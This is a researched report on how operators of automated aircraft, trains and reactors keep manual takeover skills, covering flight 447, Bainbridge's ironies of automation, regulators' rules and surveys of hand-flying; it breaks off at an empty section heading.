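# Keeping human operators able to take over from automation: manual practice and adaptive allocation of control

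## Why operators of automated systems lose practice, and two remedies

Automation in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants rarely removes people altogether. A person usually stays to monitor the machine and take over when it fails or reaches its limits. Taking over requires fallback competence, the ability to notice when to take over, work out what is wrong and control the system by hand. Safety arguments for many automated systems depend on this competence, but the same systems give operators little chance to practise it. When the automation works well, operators hardly ever do the task themselves and spend hours watching equipment that needs no attention.

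Engineers and psychologists have proposed two remedies. One is regular manual practice, either on the job or in a simulator. The other is to shift tasks between the person and the machine during work, either on a schedule or according to how busy the person is.

### What a pilot must do when the instruments fail

An airliner's crew can switch off its automation one layer at a time. The autopilot moves the flight controls to keep the aircraft on the heading, altitude or route the crew has selected, and the autothrottle controls engine thrust. The flight director calculates which control inputs the pilot should make and displays them as a pair of bars, but doesn't move the controls. A pilot with the autopilot off and the flight director on is therefore flying by hand but following a computer's instructions. In raw-data flying both are off, and the pilot reads attitude, speed, altitude and heading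 from the basic instruments and decides which control inputs to make. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, counts all hand-flying as manual flight operations, with or without a flight director, though the pilot has to think much more without one. If the crew also switches off the navigation computer, they must keep track in their heads of where the aircraft is and where it should go next, which the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

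On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising on autopilot when its airspeed readings failed. Ice crystals had probably blocked its Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air and are used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected when the speed readings stopped agreeing, and the two copilots on duty had to fly by hand while the captain rested. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, the false readings lasted about a minute at most. By then the aircraft was already leaving the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. It stalled, meaning that the wing met the air at too steep an angle to keep producing enough lift, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot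 disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

A crew in this position has three things to do:

- **Notice the failure.** On flight 447 this took no skill, because a warning announced that the autopilot had disconnected. A slowly drifting altimeter that left the autopilot engaged would give no such help.
- **Diagnose it.** The crew has to conclude, from a mixture of alarms and contradictory displays, that the speed readings are false and the aircraft itself is sound, and then pick the right procedure. The copilots said aloud that they had lost the speed indications, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. No message on their displays identified the inconsistent speeds as the problem.
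- **Fly by hand.** Here that means setting a known nose attitude and a known thrust, and holding them with small inputs. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply.

The steps do not always follow the order listed. The BEA investigators describe a safety model that assumes pilots will first steady the aircraft using basic airmanship and then quickly diagnose the fault. On flight 447, the crew lost control of the flight path early, which also made it impossible for them to understand the situation. Pilots who succeed at one step may still fail at another. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) blocked the airspeed system of a Boeing 747 simulator while working airline pilots flew it. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, and 15 identified the fault at some point. Yet 15 of the 16 also followed the false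 reading until the stall warning went off.

### Skill decay and loss of vigilance

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill over a period without practice, and it takes months. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying and tested them four months later. Pilots who had thoroughly learned to scan the instruments and move the controls retained these skills surprisingly well. The ability to recall procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. If that pattern is general, a long period of automated flying threatens a pilot's ability to diagnose problems more than the ability to scan instruments and move the controls.

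Vigilance, meaning sustained attention to a system that rarely needs action, fades much faster. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of it in the 1940s, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of work since, describes a robust decline in his subjects after the first half hour of watching. In a performance curve from one laboratory, detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent of signals. In curves from two others, it fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50, over watches of 80 and 120 minutes. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* notes that some tasks produce a decline within five minutes, although the effect on people's responses in its own task was modest. The size of the drop in a cockpit is hard to infer from these studies, because the subjects behind the three curves had a signal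 about every two minutes, while a pilot may go years without a serious instrument failure.

Psychologists also still disagree about what declines during a long watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking. A related effect, complacency, depends on how reliable the machine has been as well as on the length of the watch. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) uses the term for the finding that people miss more automation failures when the automation is more reliable.

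A remedy for one loss can leave the other untouched. Mackworth could reduce or abolish the decline in detection with a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, whereas urging his subjects to be especially attentive had no effect. But neither a break nor a call would restore a pilot's skill at recovering from a stall. Likewise, a pilot who performed perfectly in the simulator last week may still have become inattentive by the time the probes ice up, several hours into a quiet night flight.

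Years of inattention may lead to skill decay. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the navigation computer is doing also lose the mental practice of following it, though their evidence for this link is only a correlation among 16 people.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with examples from the flight deck. It begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator's role, but still leaves the operator every task that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, chiefly watching the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong.

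Taking over from automation requires skill in manual control. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge writes that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how far to move a control and when, so a former expert who has been monitoring may now perform like a novice. Such an operator has to act and wait for the result, and then cannot easily tell whether a bad result comes from the fault or from a clumsy input. The takeover also happens when something is abnormal, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

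The evidence that experienced operators lose their skills without practice is weak. The studies that Bainbridge cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and she gives no measurements of experts whose skills had declined. The 1971 pilot experiment suggests that hand skills persist without practice, at least over four months.

Bainbridge's argument about knowledge fits that experiment better. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. She adds that even a well-practised, alert operator can lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators might arrive in the control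 room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over at once has no time to do this.

Operators also have trouble monitoring an automated system. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge was writing about control rooms, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to people who supervise AI agents.

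Bainbridge's recommendations depend on how fast a failure unfolds. A process that is simple and cheap to stop should stop automatically. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, engineers must supply a reliable automatic response. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Many systems fit neither case. For example, an aircraft in the air cannot shut down, and its crew often has a few minutes to respond. To maintain manual skills, Bainbridge proposed letting the operator take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she added, "then simulator practice must be provided."

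In her view, a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a high-fidelity one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore require the greatest investment in operator training.

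### The remedies and the loss each one addresses

**Practice in live operation** brings Bainbridge's hands-on period into everyday work. On an ordinary flight, the pilot switches off the autopilot, and perhaps the flight director too, and flies part of the route by hand to prevent skill decay. The skills exercised depend on which systems are switched off. Casner and colleagues think that hand-flying with a flight director is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. Crews also have good reason to practice at quiet moments in decent weather, and they don't deliberately disable an airspeed system with passengers aboard, so live practice exercises manual control more readily than diagnosis.

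**Simulator practice** also targets skill decay, and it can include diagnosis, because an instructor can make any instrument fail at any time. Its weakness is that the exercise may differ from the real event. Both copilots of flight 447 had practised responding to unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. The BEA found that the exercise was set in the climb shortly after take-off, with no alarm triggered, and that neither copilot had trained for the procedure, or for hand-flying, at high altitude. Simulator sessions are also poor practice for noticing failures, since pilots expect them there.

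**Hand-back periods** are planned intervals during which the operator takes over a task that is normally automated. Under static automation, by contrast, the machine keeps the same tasks throughout a period of work. Hand-back periods resemble Bainbridge's spells of manual control, but they are mainly meant to maintain vigilance by interrupting monitoring and making the operator look closely at the process. They should also refresh the operator's understanding of the current situation. Any benefit to skill is a by-product, and a few minutes of routine control would give no practice in diagnosing faults. Bainbridge warned against trying to keep operators alert by deliberately making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

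In **adaptive automation**, the system changes who does a task in response to a trigger, such as an event, a fall in performance, a measure of workload or a bodily signal. (In adaptable automation, the person decides when tasks change hands.) Bainbridge describes an early version by Chu and Rouse (1979), in which the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting and the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting and the autopilot was on. This protects the operator from overload. To protect vigilance, the system also has to return work to an operator who has too little to do, though this helps manual skill only if the returned work happens to exercise it.

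The early studies in Bainbridge's review showed some problems with adaptive allocation. The operator must always know which tasks the computer holds, or the two become like a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible. People also need time to change from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. In a 1972 paper, Sinaiko observed that operators were content to leave most assignments to the computer when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A system that takes tasks away from busy operators therefore conflicts with their tendency to take more control under heavy loads.

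This evidence does not show how much practice, or how many hand-backs, would be enough. The FAA advises airlines against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Before anyone could say that a remedy works well enough, researchers would have to test operators with unexpected failures, after a known time without practice and a known time on watch, and compare them with a group that went without the remedy. They would have to score noticing, diagnosis and control separately, since the pilots in the 747 simulator could do well on one and badly on another, and also score the takeover as a whole. They would also have to count the errors that hand-flying and hand-backs introduce on ordinary days. Even a clear improvement would not show whether takeovers succeed often enough for the system that depends on them.

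## What regulators require and recommend

Regulators have had to decide how much manual practice to ask for without knowing how much is enough. In the United States, airlines must train their pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. Regulators only offer advice on hand flying with passengers aboard, and the American and European aviation agencies advise differently. A few rules in aviation, rail and nuclear power set a minimum number of landings, hours or shifts.

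### The FAA's advice, 2013 to 2022

The FAA's one-page safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002, January 2013) encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in both training and everyday service. An analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. The agency reasoned that continuous use of the autopilot and autothrottle does not reinforce manual skills and could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into an undesired state. It gave no figure for the increase in errors and no evidence that lack of practice had caused it.

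In the alert, the FAA asked airlines to look after pilots on augmented crews, the enlarged crews of long flights, who may get little time at the controls. It also suggested that pilots practise when workload is low and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. That airspace includes the usual cruising altitudes of airliners, where the copilots of flight 447 had to fly by hand without having trained for it. Such practice would not have prepared them for this, so they would have needed simulator training.

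In May 2017 the FAA issued a second, much more specific alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007), which adopted the recommendations of an industry committee. The FAA said airlines should encourage pilots to fly the entire departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the whole flight, where conditions and airspace rules permit. Pilots should also practise with different systems switched off, up to raw-data flying without the autothrottle. The captain decides case by case, weighing factors such as weather, terrain, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against blanket policies, such as never flying by hand at night or always doing so in clear daylight.

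The November 2022 circular, AC 120-123, carries over most of this. *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a paper the United States presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, traces the circular from a 1996 FAA report on flight-deck design, through a 2013 joint study by regulators, industry and researchers, to a draft for public comment in February 2022. In the final text, the FAA dropped the words "when conditions permit" from the sentence about flying whole departures, arrivals and flights, but kept the list of factors for the captain to weigh.

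The circular also supports its recommendations with operational data, which show that pilots on average control the aircraft by hand for only a small part of the flight, usually just take-off and landing. The FAA thinks this may leave them without the proficiency they need to take over suddenly. Analyses of accidents and incidents had also identified declining manual skills as a potential vulnerability, and an airline that insists too much on automation may be eroding those skills. The agency therefore wants airlines to say how pilots should regain proficiency after an absence, and to give the extra pilots on long flights regular time in a control seat.

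None of this guidance is binding. In its alerts, the FAA recommends actions but accepts that others may work as well. It lists the circular as active, but states that the circular lacks the force of law and describes one acceptable way, among others, of meeting the training rules. An airline that tells its pilots to leave the autopilot on from shortly after take-off until shortly before landing therefore goes against FAA advice but breaks no rule. Only surveys and audits can show how many airlines do this.

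### What US airlines must train

The binding part is in Part 121 of the US aviation regulations, which governs the airlines. Shortly before the 2017 alert, the FAA added six items to the training that Part 121 requires:

- slow flight under manual control
- loss of reliable airspeed, again under manual control
- a manually flown instrument departure and arrival
- recovery from an upset, in which the aircraft has departed from its normal range of attitudes or speeds
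- prevention of a stall and recovery from one
- recovery from a bounced landing

The 2022 circular's list of required manoeuvres also includes a take-off with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach with an engine out, as well as ordinary take-offs, climbs, descents and landings by hand. The list does not specify any hours of hand-flying.

US airline pilots must now practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed, because the crew of flight 447 faced that fault. The FAA concedes that many of the required exercises are well known and repetitive, and may not measure a pilot's underlying skill outside those exercises. It wants airlines to add scenarios that pilots do not expect, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, with no flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control.

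The agency also wants exercises to run to their natural end. Its example is a runaway trim, in which the system that balances the aircraft's nose-up and nose-down forces keeps moving when it should stop. If the instructor ends the exercise once the aircraft is stable, it tests only the pilot's immediate reactions, and the crew doesn't have to diagnose the problem, work through checklists, talk to controllers and land an aircraft that handles badly. Likewise, a pilot who hand-flies only the last few miles of an approach, with flaps and landing gear already set, shows certain physical skills but very little planning.

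These recommendations reflect the FAA's finding, from accident and incident reports, that manual flying errors during abnormal events followed a pattern related to weak cognitive skills. In the 1971 experiment, too, hand skills held up better than the ability to recognise abnormal situations. Yet the regulations make the manoeuvres compulsory and largely leave it to airlines to include surprise, which is what tests whether pilots can notice and diagnose a problem.

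### The warning against quotas

The FAA first told airlines in 2017 to avoid quotas for hand-flying, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". By 2022 it had added that the evidence should be "validated".

The FAA gave no figure of its own on either occasion for how much hand-flying pilots need, although the 2017 alert refers readers to the NASA simulator study by Casner and colleagues. The FAA did not say so, but the most likely explanation is that it knew of no amount of hand-flying, in any stated conditions, that anyone had shown to keep an airline pilot competent, since it would have had every reason to publish such a figure.

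Hours would be an awkward unit for manual practice, because an hour spent holding a steady altitude with the flight director on would count the same as an hour of raw-data approaches in gusty weather. A monthly quota might also push pilots to fly manually on unsuitable days to make up their hours, which would conflict with the captain's judgement that the FAA wants to protect.

Without a required number of hours, an airline can provide what the FAA calls "appropriate opportunities" for hand-flying by allowing a great deal or very little, and it cannot show that its pilots have had enough. Airlines could instead test their pilots, and the FAA does want them to evaluate manual proficiency regularly. Testing doesn't require knowing how much practice is enough, but a test shows only how a pilot flew that day. To say how long the result stays valid, an airline would need to know how fast the skill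 fades.

### EASA's reservations

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a bulletin on manual flying in April 2013 and revised it on 23 June 2025. In the revision, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), SIB 2013-05R1, EASA accepts that continuous use of automation could degrade pilots' ability to handle the aircraft. It encourages airlines to consider emphasising manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in service. It also recommends the FAA's circular as a source of guidance, but reads it as leaving room for a great deal of hand-flying on ordinary flights. EASA, by contrast, wants a careful assessment of the conditions in which pilots may practise on commercial flights before they do so.

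EASA wants airlines to write the conditions for hand-flying into their manuals because crews lose the benefits of automation when they switch it off. Automation has made routine procedures more timely and precise, reduced opportunities for error and generally lowered workload, so that crews can attend to monitoring. In its list of things to consider, EASA still discourages practice in airspace with reduced vertical separation. It also asks airlines to use flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flight data, to see how often and how far flights deviate from the usual precision, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

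EASA says its bulletin is for information only and that the safety concern does not currently warrant a Safety Directive, which would bind airlines. It does not explain how it reached that judgement. European airlines' practices still vary. The 2025 text describes some airlines that require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, and others that encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

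The two agencies' positions overlap. The FAA also tells crews to consider traffic, weather and workload, and it asks airlines to formally assess the risk of any threats during manual flight that they find in their data. Both agencies leave the decision to the airline and its captains. But the FAA's model policy encourages hand-flying unless circumstances count against it, while EASA wants airlines to work out the suitable circumstances beforehand. Neither agency compares the risk that extra hand-flying adds on ordinary days with the risk it removes when a pilot later has to take over, though that comparison would settle which starting point is better.

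Flight data monitoring can supply only part of that comparison. It immediately records a pilot's deviation from the intended path on a hand-flown arrival. The benefit of the practice would be a takeover that goes well, perhaps years later, and a single airline may see too few serious takeovers to notice any difference. An airline that adjusted its policy by counting deviations would therefore tend to reduce hand-flying even if the practice was worthwhile. It could make better use of the same recordings by tracking whether pilots who fly by hand more often become more precise at it, although this would reveal little about who could diagnose a false airspeed reading.

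### Recent landings for airline pilots

The FAA does enforce one quota. 14 CFR 121.439 (*Pilot qualification*) requires every airline pilot serving as a required crew member to have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. Pilots can do these in an approved full flight simulator. The rule was in this form on 17 July 2026 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. No proposal from May to August 2026 in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* has a title that suggests a change to this rule or a new rule on manual flying.

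A pilot who lets this recency lapse must make three take-offs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. These must include a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient, and may require further manoeuvres first.

This rule adds nothing to most pilots' practice, because they already fly take-offs and landings by hand. It affects pilots who have been away or who seldom get the controls on long flights. It does not cover the flight between take-off and landing, which is when most situations arise in which an autopilot might hand over control. It also does not require anyone to judge the quality of the three landings unless the pilot's recency has lapsed.

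The airline rule also does not specify how much of the work the pilot must do. The corresponding rule for commuter and charter flights, 14 CFR 135.247 (*Pilot qualifications* in the eCFR), is worded more strictly. It requires a captain carrying passengers to have made the three take-offs and landings "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls", a phrase that does not appear in the airline rule.

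### Manual driving on automatic trains

US railway regulations come closer to Bainbridge's proposal of a short spell of hands-on control. Where a control system drives a train fully automatically, 49 CFR 236.927 requires the railroad to state, in a safety plan for the system, which hazards it relies on the locomotive engineer to deal with. The railroad must train engineers for failures that involve those hazards, including a return to fully manual driving, and it must keep their manual skills up. According to the text that FindLaw, a legal publisher, gives as current in January 2025, the engineer has to start and stop the train by hand for "an appropriate number of trips" and also do at least one of the following:

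- drive a train manually for a four-hour work period
- spend at least four hours driving manually in a simulator
- follow some other arrangement, which the railroad must discuss with the employees' representatives and the Federal Railroad Administration must approve

Here the law does require manual practice for people who look after an automatic system, and it sets the length at four hours. The railroad decides how often the practice takes place and must specify this in its plan. The regulation therefore allows four hours every month or four hours every year, which are very different remedies for skill decay. The four hours only have to be spent at the controls. An engineer could complete them on a day when nothing went wrong, so any evidence about the ability to notice and diagnose a failure has to come from the separate training in failure scenarios.

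### Shifts and requalification for reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors and their operators. Its rule 10 CFR 55.53, in *Licenses* in the eCFR, requires power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. That comes to 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Operators of research and other non-power reactors need only four hours a quarter. A power reactor operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant and every shift handover, before returning to licensed duties.

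The NRC set the minimum in 1987 and explained it in the Federal Register (1987), the US government's official journal. An earlier draft had required operators to be "actively and extensively engaged", but many commenters could not tell how much work that meant. The NRC replaced the phrase with a minimum number of shifts in which the operator must hold a crew post that requires a licence and carry out its duties. The purpose was to keep people without current knowledge of the plant off shift. The notice cites no study to support choosing seven shifts over another number. The NRC also acknowledged that it lacked extensive data on how much a better licensing process improves human performance, which limited the accuracy of its cost and benefit estimates for the rule.

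Requiring a minimum number of shifts seems a sensible way to keep operators familiar with the plant, but it is a poor measure of their ability to take over from automation. On a plant that runs steadily, an operator could meet the minimum with about sixty hours of watching instruments and hardly touch a control.

A separate rule on skill, 10 CFR 55.59, requires each operator to complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, pass a comprehensive written examination and take an annual operating test. The eCFR text lists 27 control manipulations and plant events to cover where they apply to the plant's design. Operators go through twelve of them every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant, loss of electrical power and large changes of power with the control rods in manual. They go through the other fifteen every two years, including the failure of a nuclear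 instrument and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the chain reaction. Operators may use a simulator for any they do not perform at the plant.

That requirement covers far more of what a takeover involves than three landings do, because it includes abnormal events and someone grades the result. Two provisions loosen it. Senior operators get credit for directing other people's manipulations, so they can complete the list without moving a control. The NRC may also approve a programme that the plant's owner has based on a systematic analysis of the job, in place of the list. Even without these provisions, the requirement would not measure vigilance, because operators expect trouble in a scheduled test.

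The NRC has also relaxed its requirement to test operators itself. In 1987 it required every operator to pass an examination given by NRC staff at least once during each six-year licence. Commissioner Bernthal objected that this was too inflexible for plants that tested their operators well. The current rule lets the NRC accept the owner's certification that an operator has passed. Commissioner Asselstine thought the 1987 rule should have required every plant to have a simulator modelled on its own control room. Like Bainbridge, he thought that operators learn more by moving controls and watching the plant respond than by memorising procedures.

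The shift minimum and the requalification rule were still in force on 6 August 2026, but the NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under Executive Order 14300. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not list Part 55, which contains both rules, among the parts it would amend. Another proposal, on licensing, decommissioning and "operational oversight", was due on 14 September, with a final rule planned for 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). It is unclear from the title whether that proposal would change the operators' rules.

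The NRC has already dropped the minimum number of shifts for operators at some new reactors. On 30 March 2026 it published Part 53, an alternative set of rules that, according to its announcement, applicants can use for any type of reactor. *Training, examination, and proficiency program* in the eCFR requires the owner of a Part 53 plant to run a programme in which operators do their jobs "as needed to maintain proficiency" and stay familiar with the state of the plant. Operators must take a full requalification examination at least every 24 months, and any who fail stay off licensed duties until retrained and re-examined.

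The NRC has to approve each proficiency programme as part of the plant's operating licence. A plant that seldom needs its operators can therefore propose a different amount of practice from one that needs them daily, instead of following a fixed rule of seven shifts a quarter. But unless the applicant or the NRC has measured how quickly operators of that plant design lose their proficiency, the amount set for each plant will be arbitrary, much as the NRC's choice was in 1987.

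## Surveys and audits of how much manual practice takes place

The FAA advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights but does not require it. Government auditors, an airline association and a training company have each asked airlines or pilots how much hand flying takes place. The answers, together with a little recorded flight data, suggest that many pilots fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight. Company policy and fear of punishment are among the reasons.

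### The Inspector General's audit

Between March 2014 and November 2015, auditors from the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, visited nine airlines picked at random from 81. They interviewed the airlines' managers, most of their pilot groups and the FAA offices that oversee them. Their report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), concluded that the FAA was "not well positioned" to determine how often airline pilots fly manually.

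Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation 90 per cent of the time, but told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA had also not determined whether its 2013 safety alert had led to more hand-flying.

Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which resembles the FAA's advice to practise when workload is low. Its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the pilots had little opportunity to practise even though the airline's manual allowed it.

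The auditors also found that none of the initial simulator training programmes they reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying, and that neither the FAA nor the airlines tracked which exercises pilots flew by hand. A pilot who carried out evaluations on the FAA's behalf said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. These findings predate 2019, when the hand-flown manoeuvres in the FAA's new training rule became compulsory.

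The auditors chose the nine airlines at random, so their sample is better than a group of volunteers, but it is still very small. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying, so the share among all 81 airlines could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half.

### What became of the recommendations

The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures of how well pilots monitor the aircraft, so that airlines could use them in training and evaluation. They also recommended that it develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough training opportunities to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual skills.

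The FAA declined to base training on such measures and instead offered guidance on the duties of the monitoring pilot. The ACT ARC, an industry committee that advises the FAA on airline training, also asked for guidance on training pilots for that role. The FAA accepted the second recommendation but said its 2013 training rule, which added the hand-flown manoeuvres, already covered it. The DOT Office of Inspector General objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra manoeuvres would be enough, and left both recommendations "open and unresolved".

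Three years later the Inspector General was more satisfied. In *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, Scovel (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken steps to emphasise manual flying and monitoring skills, as his office had recommended. The training rule had come into force that month. However, he did not mention a standard for how much practice is enough when he discussed automation, or say whether his office had closed either recommendation. He also repeated the 90 per cent estimate from 2016.

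A further audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022), found that the FAA did not require airlines to have policies on managing automation, although the agency had indicated that it did. Of the 29 national aviation authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire, 22 said they required such policies, but a policy can tell pilots to leave the autopilot on rather than fly manually. The auditors recommended that the FAA issue guidance on these policies and then check that airlines' policies, procedures and training were consistent with it. The FAA agreed, and published its circular on flight path management four months later. The check would show what airlines tell their pilots to do, which the FAA did not know in 2016.

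### The FAA and MITRE survey

The FAA had meanwhile designed a survey with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to find out how airlines and charter operators had responded to the FAA's 2017 alert. The FAA's October 2020 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), gave a planned total of 1,224 respondents, which the agency later reduced to 972. According to the supporting statement for the FAA's *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*, 324 people would answer each of three questionnaires, one for managers responsible for operations and standards, one for safety managers and one for training managers.

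Operators do not publish their policies on manual flying, and the FAA said in the clearance record of January 2022 that it had found no other source for this information. Participation in the survey was to be voluntary and anonymous, and a summary was due about six months after data collection ended. Neither the FAA nor MITRE appears to have published results. Even a full set of answers would have described policies and procedures rather than how much pilots fly by hand.

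### Minutes per flight

Flight recorders give better evidence of how much pilots fly manually, because they do not depend on anyone's memory or candour. In a March 2024 advisory, *Manual Flight Operations*, the Regional Aviation Safety Group – Pan America used such data to report that manual flight took up less than five minutes of a flight on average at three large airlines. The group considered this in line with FAA data. It did not name the airlines, give the number of flights or separate raw-data flying from flying with a flight director.

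This is probably well below what FAA officials had estimated. If automation flies 90 per cent of a two-hour flight, the pilots fly the other 12 minutes. Five minutes would be 10 per cent of a flight only if the flight lasted 50 minutes.

Each pilot also gets only part of the five minutes, because one pilot usually flies while the other monitors. If two pilots divide the flying equally, one who makes 20 short flights a week averages less than 50 minutes a week at the controls. One who makes four long flights a week averages less than ten minutes a week, or about 40 minutes a month, compared with the ten hours in the FAA's example quota.

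### What pilots told IATA

The largest survey is by IATA, the airlines' trade association, which sent 42 questions to more than 8,000 people in the industry. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) gives the answers of 5,650 pilots, 56 per cent of them captains. Only 224 said they were based in North America, so we can learn little from the survey about how US airlines have responded to the FAA.

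The pilots were asked what proportion of their approaches they flew with parts of the automation switched off. More than half of those who answered said they never flew one with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off.

| Systems switched off | Pilots who answered | Answered "0%" of approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 3,276 | 614 (19%) |
| Autopilot and autothrottle | 3,155 | 1,375 (44%) |
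| Autopilot, autothrottle and flight director | 3,113 | 1,650 (53%) |

The first row is hard to interpret. Pilots land most airliners by hand, and many respondents said they disconnect the autopilot about 1,000 feet above the ground, which leaves roughly a minute and a half of manual flying. Some pilots with this habit might answer that they fly every approach with the autopilot off, as 526 respondents did, while others might answer that they never do. The last row is probably more reliable, since pilots are less likely to switch off all three systems routinely.

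Hand-flying at high altitude was rarer still. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots, about 4 per cent, reported doing it recently in the cruise, the phase in which the crew of flight 447 suddenly had to fly by hand. Pilots are generally required to use the autopilot in the airspace where airliners cruise, and IATA found that they seldom train for this phase in the simulator either.

The Regional Aviation Safety Group – Pan America, quoting these results, reports that 22 per cent of Latin American and Caribbean respondents had recent experience of flying approaches by hand. However, pilots could tick several boxes, and the 22 per cent matches the share of all ticks, not the share of pilots. In the survey as a whole, 2,444 of 3,778 pilots, or 65 per cent, ticked the box for flying approaches by hand.

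### What stops pilots from practising

Airline policy on manual flying differs sharply between regions. In IATA's survey, 57 per cent of European respondents said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without any limitations, against 13 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa and 36 per cent overall. Many airlines allow hand-flying below 10,000 feet or in good weather, so a "no" does not mean a ban. But 1,238 of 4,044 pilots said their airline wanted the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible before landing. Some reported bans on raw-data approaches or on switching off the autothrottle.

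About a third of pilots ranked airline policies that favour automation first among eight possible causes of declining manual skill, more than chose any other cause. Lack of practice came second, though restrictive policies are one reason for that lack. Pilots also choose not to fly by hand in some conditions. When asked when they would avoid it, they most often mentioned bad weather and poor visibility, followed by heavy traffic and fatigue. The FAA also advises caution in most of these circumstances.

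Fear of punishment is harder to justify on safety grounds as a reason to avoid flying by hand. A pilot flying by hand is more likely to produce a deviation that flight data monitoring will pick up. One respondent wrote that monitoring "is used to punish pilots" and that nobody takes the risk as a result. Another wrote that their airline's manuals appear to encourage hand-flying, but that the airline punishes any incident in which the pilot could have used the automation. These comments show that the fear exists at some airlines, but not how common it is.

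The Regional Aviation Safety Group – Pan America recommended that airlines tolerate larger deviations by crews practising manual flying until their skills improve. Without this allowance, pilots whose skills have already faded would risk the most by practising.

Pilots chose whether to take part in the survey, and those who care about hand-flying may have been more likely to reply. The number of responses also fell from 5,650 on the first question to 3,113 on the one about switching off all automation. Applying the percentages to all airline pilots is therefore risky. But the gap between Europe and the Middle East is so wide that selection alone is unlikely to explain it.

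### What training managers told IDT

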